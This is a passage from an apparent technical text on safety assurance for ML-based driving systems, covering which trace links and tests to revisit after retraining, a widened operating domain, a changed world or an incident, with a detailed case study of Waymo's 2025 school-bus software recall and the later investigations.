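Alarms and incidents are useful only if they lead to corrections. Hodge and colleagues explain that a shift in the data may require retraining both the model and its out-of-distribution detector, and that engineers must also update the ODD and the safety case. The following procedure applies this advice to the trace links described earlier and is not a published method. A "suspect" link is one that an engineer must review before relying on it again, though it may turn out to be sound.

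| Change | Suspect links | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Detector requirements to test reports; hazards to recorded miss rates; monitors to the old model | All slices, including those the retraining did not target; the monitors; the whole car |
| Wider ODD | Hazards to conditions; requirements to their ODD; conditions to data targets | All combinations with the new condition; the ODD monitor near the new limit |
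| Changed world | Requirements to assumptions; data to the ODD; risk estimates to exposure figures | Affected slices, with new recordings; counts of how often each condition occurs |
| Incident | The hazard to every component involved; those components to their other hazards | A replay and variations of it; every function that uses the changed output |

Retraining usually leaves the links from hazards to requirements intact, because they do not depend on the network's weights. The links to test results do depend on the weights, and the gap query described earlier can find reports from an old version. As the wheelchair experiment showed, engineers should retest even the groups they did not mean to change. A filter's thresholds also need checking, because the filter relies on the model's own outputs. The success counts in CUBICS should restart or be heavily discounted.

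**A wider ODD** keeps old results valid for the old conditions, provided the detector has not changed. Suppose engineers add one fog class to the valet study's attribute table. The number of combinations rises from 1,350 to 1,620, because the new class can occur with

5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations

of the other attributes. At 300 encounters each, that is 81,000 more trials. If the engineers only need to cover every pair of conditions, five new cases are enough, one for each class of ambient light, or 1,500 trials.

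The table's fog classes already cover every visibility from zero upwards, so a new class based on visibility has to split one of them. Dividing "under 60 metres" at 30 metres removes 270 combinations and creates 540. If testers recorded the measured visibility, they can sort the old encounters into the two new classes. If they recorded only the class, they have to repeat the tests for all 540 combinations. Engineers should also recheck the table for gaps and overlaps.

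Changes in the world can undermine the safety argument even if the car stays the same. The response depends on what changed. If dimmer lamps alter the images but not the meaning of the labels, testers need new images and a new miss rate. If delivery robots appear, the ontology needs a new class, with labels and tests for it. If the operator decides to count people on scooters as pedestrians, testers have to update the old labels to match the new definition before recalculating the miss rate. In each case, reviewers first check the links to written assumptions, such as the assumption that a pedestrian's lower half is visible. Unwritten assumptions have no links, so a program cannot mark them for review.

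After an incident, engineers need to trace the harmful behaviour back to the components and requirements involved, then look for other hazards that depend on the same components. They also need to determine which of the five mismatches, if any, explains the behaviour. A correction tested only by replaying the incident may fail in a slightly different one.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must stop until the signals end. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 driverless vehicles because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for such a bus and then driven on too early. The company described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

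The software included functions that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move on. The functions already existed, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. Those predictions were an input to the functions, so the release made the functions dangerous without changing them.

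The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own field monitoring. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company corrected the software in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

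Federal investigators opened their inquiry after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around the front of a stopped school bus. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a company spokesperson said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. This account suggests that the car lacked information, whereas the recall report describes a wrong priority.

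KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer, who believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. But violations continued. By late January 2026, according to Blad, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases, some after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

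NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases in Austin, on 12 January. An unoccupied Waymo car approached a stopped school bus facing the other way on an undivided road. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and as of March the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

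The conservative default worked at first, because the car stopped and asked for help, but the independent check then failed. The hazard analysis should therefore include remote assistants as a component with its own error rate, and engineers need to test what the assistants can see and how they respond under time pressure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after the date on which Waymo reported that it had corrected every vehicle. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify the causes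 of the later incidents.

What follows for an ontology is analysis, since the recall and investigation documents do not describe Waymo's internal concepts. The class "school bus" is too broad for the safety rule. A moving school bus may deserve priority, but a car must wait for one with active signals. Direction matters as well, because many US states exempt oncoming drivers if a barrier or median divides the road. It also affects whether the car can see the signals. A simplified version of the concept would be:

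- Loading_School_Bus ≡ School_Bus ⊓ ∃has_signal.(Flashing_Red_Light ⊔ Extended_Stop_Arm)
- Must_Stay_Stopped ≡ Vehicle ⊓ (∃follows.Loading_School_Bus ⊔ ∃meets_on_undivided_road.Loading_School_Bus)
- Must_Stay_Stopped ⊓ Moving_To_Clear_Path ⊑ ⊥

Under the last line, a vehicle that must stay stopped may not move to clear the way. A reasoner could use this rule to reject the action described in the recall, but it would not have rejected the action of 12 January if the software had entered the assistant's answer as "no active signals". For that case, engineers need a default that treats a stopped school bus as loading until a sensor has confirmed that its signals are off, although the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked, empty bus.

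The recall would put several links in doubt. After the August release, engineers should have reviewed the tests of every function that used the new predictions, including the one for priority vehicles. The recall report does not specify whether the prediction method was a learned component or which tests Waymo had run. After the January case, the links from the bus hazard to signal recognition and remote assistance need review too. The repeated tests should vary the signals, their visibility, the direction of approach, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. Other drivers matter because several pass the bus in the NTSB's account, which might make waiting look like a mistake.

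Two later Waymo recalls involve responses to hazards as well as their detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might enter motorway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Retesting only the detector would miss errors in how the car prioritises hazards.

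To judge whether a correction has worked, engineers need the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. An absence of citations since March is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the district's cases, so this evidence did not depend on the cars' own perception. If such cameras covered 3,000 independent encounters without a violation, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below about 0.1% for the kinds of encounter in the sample.
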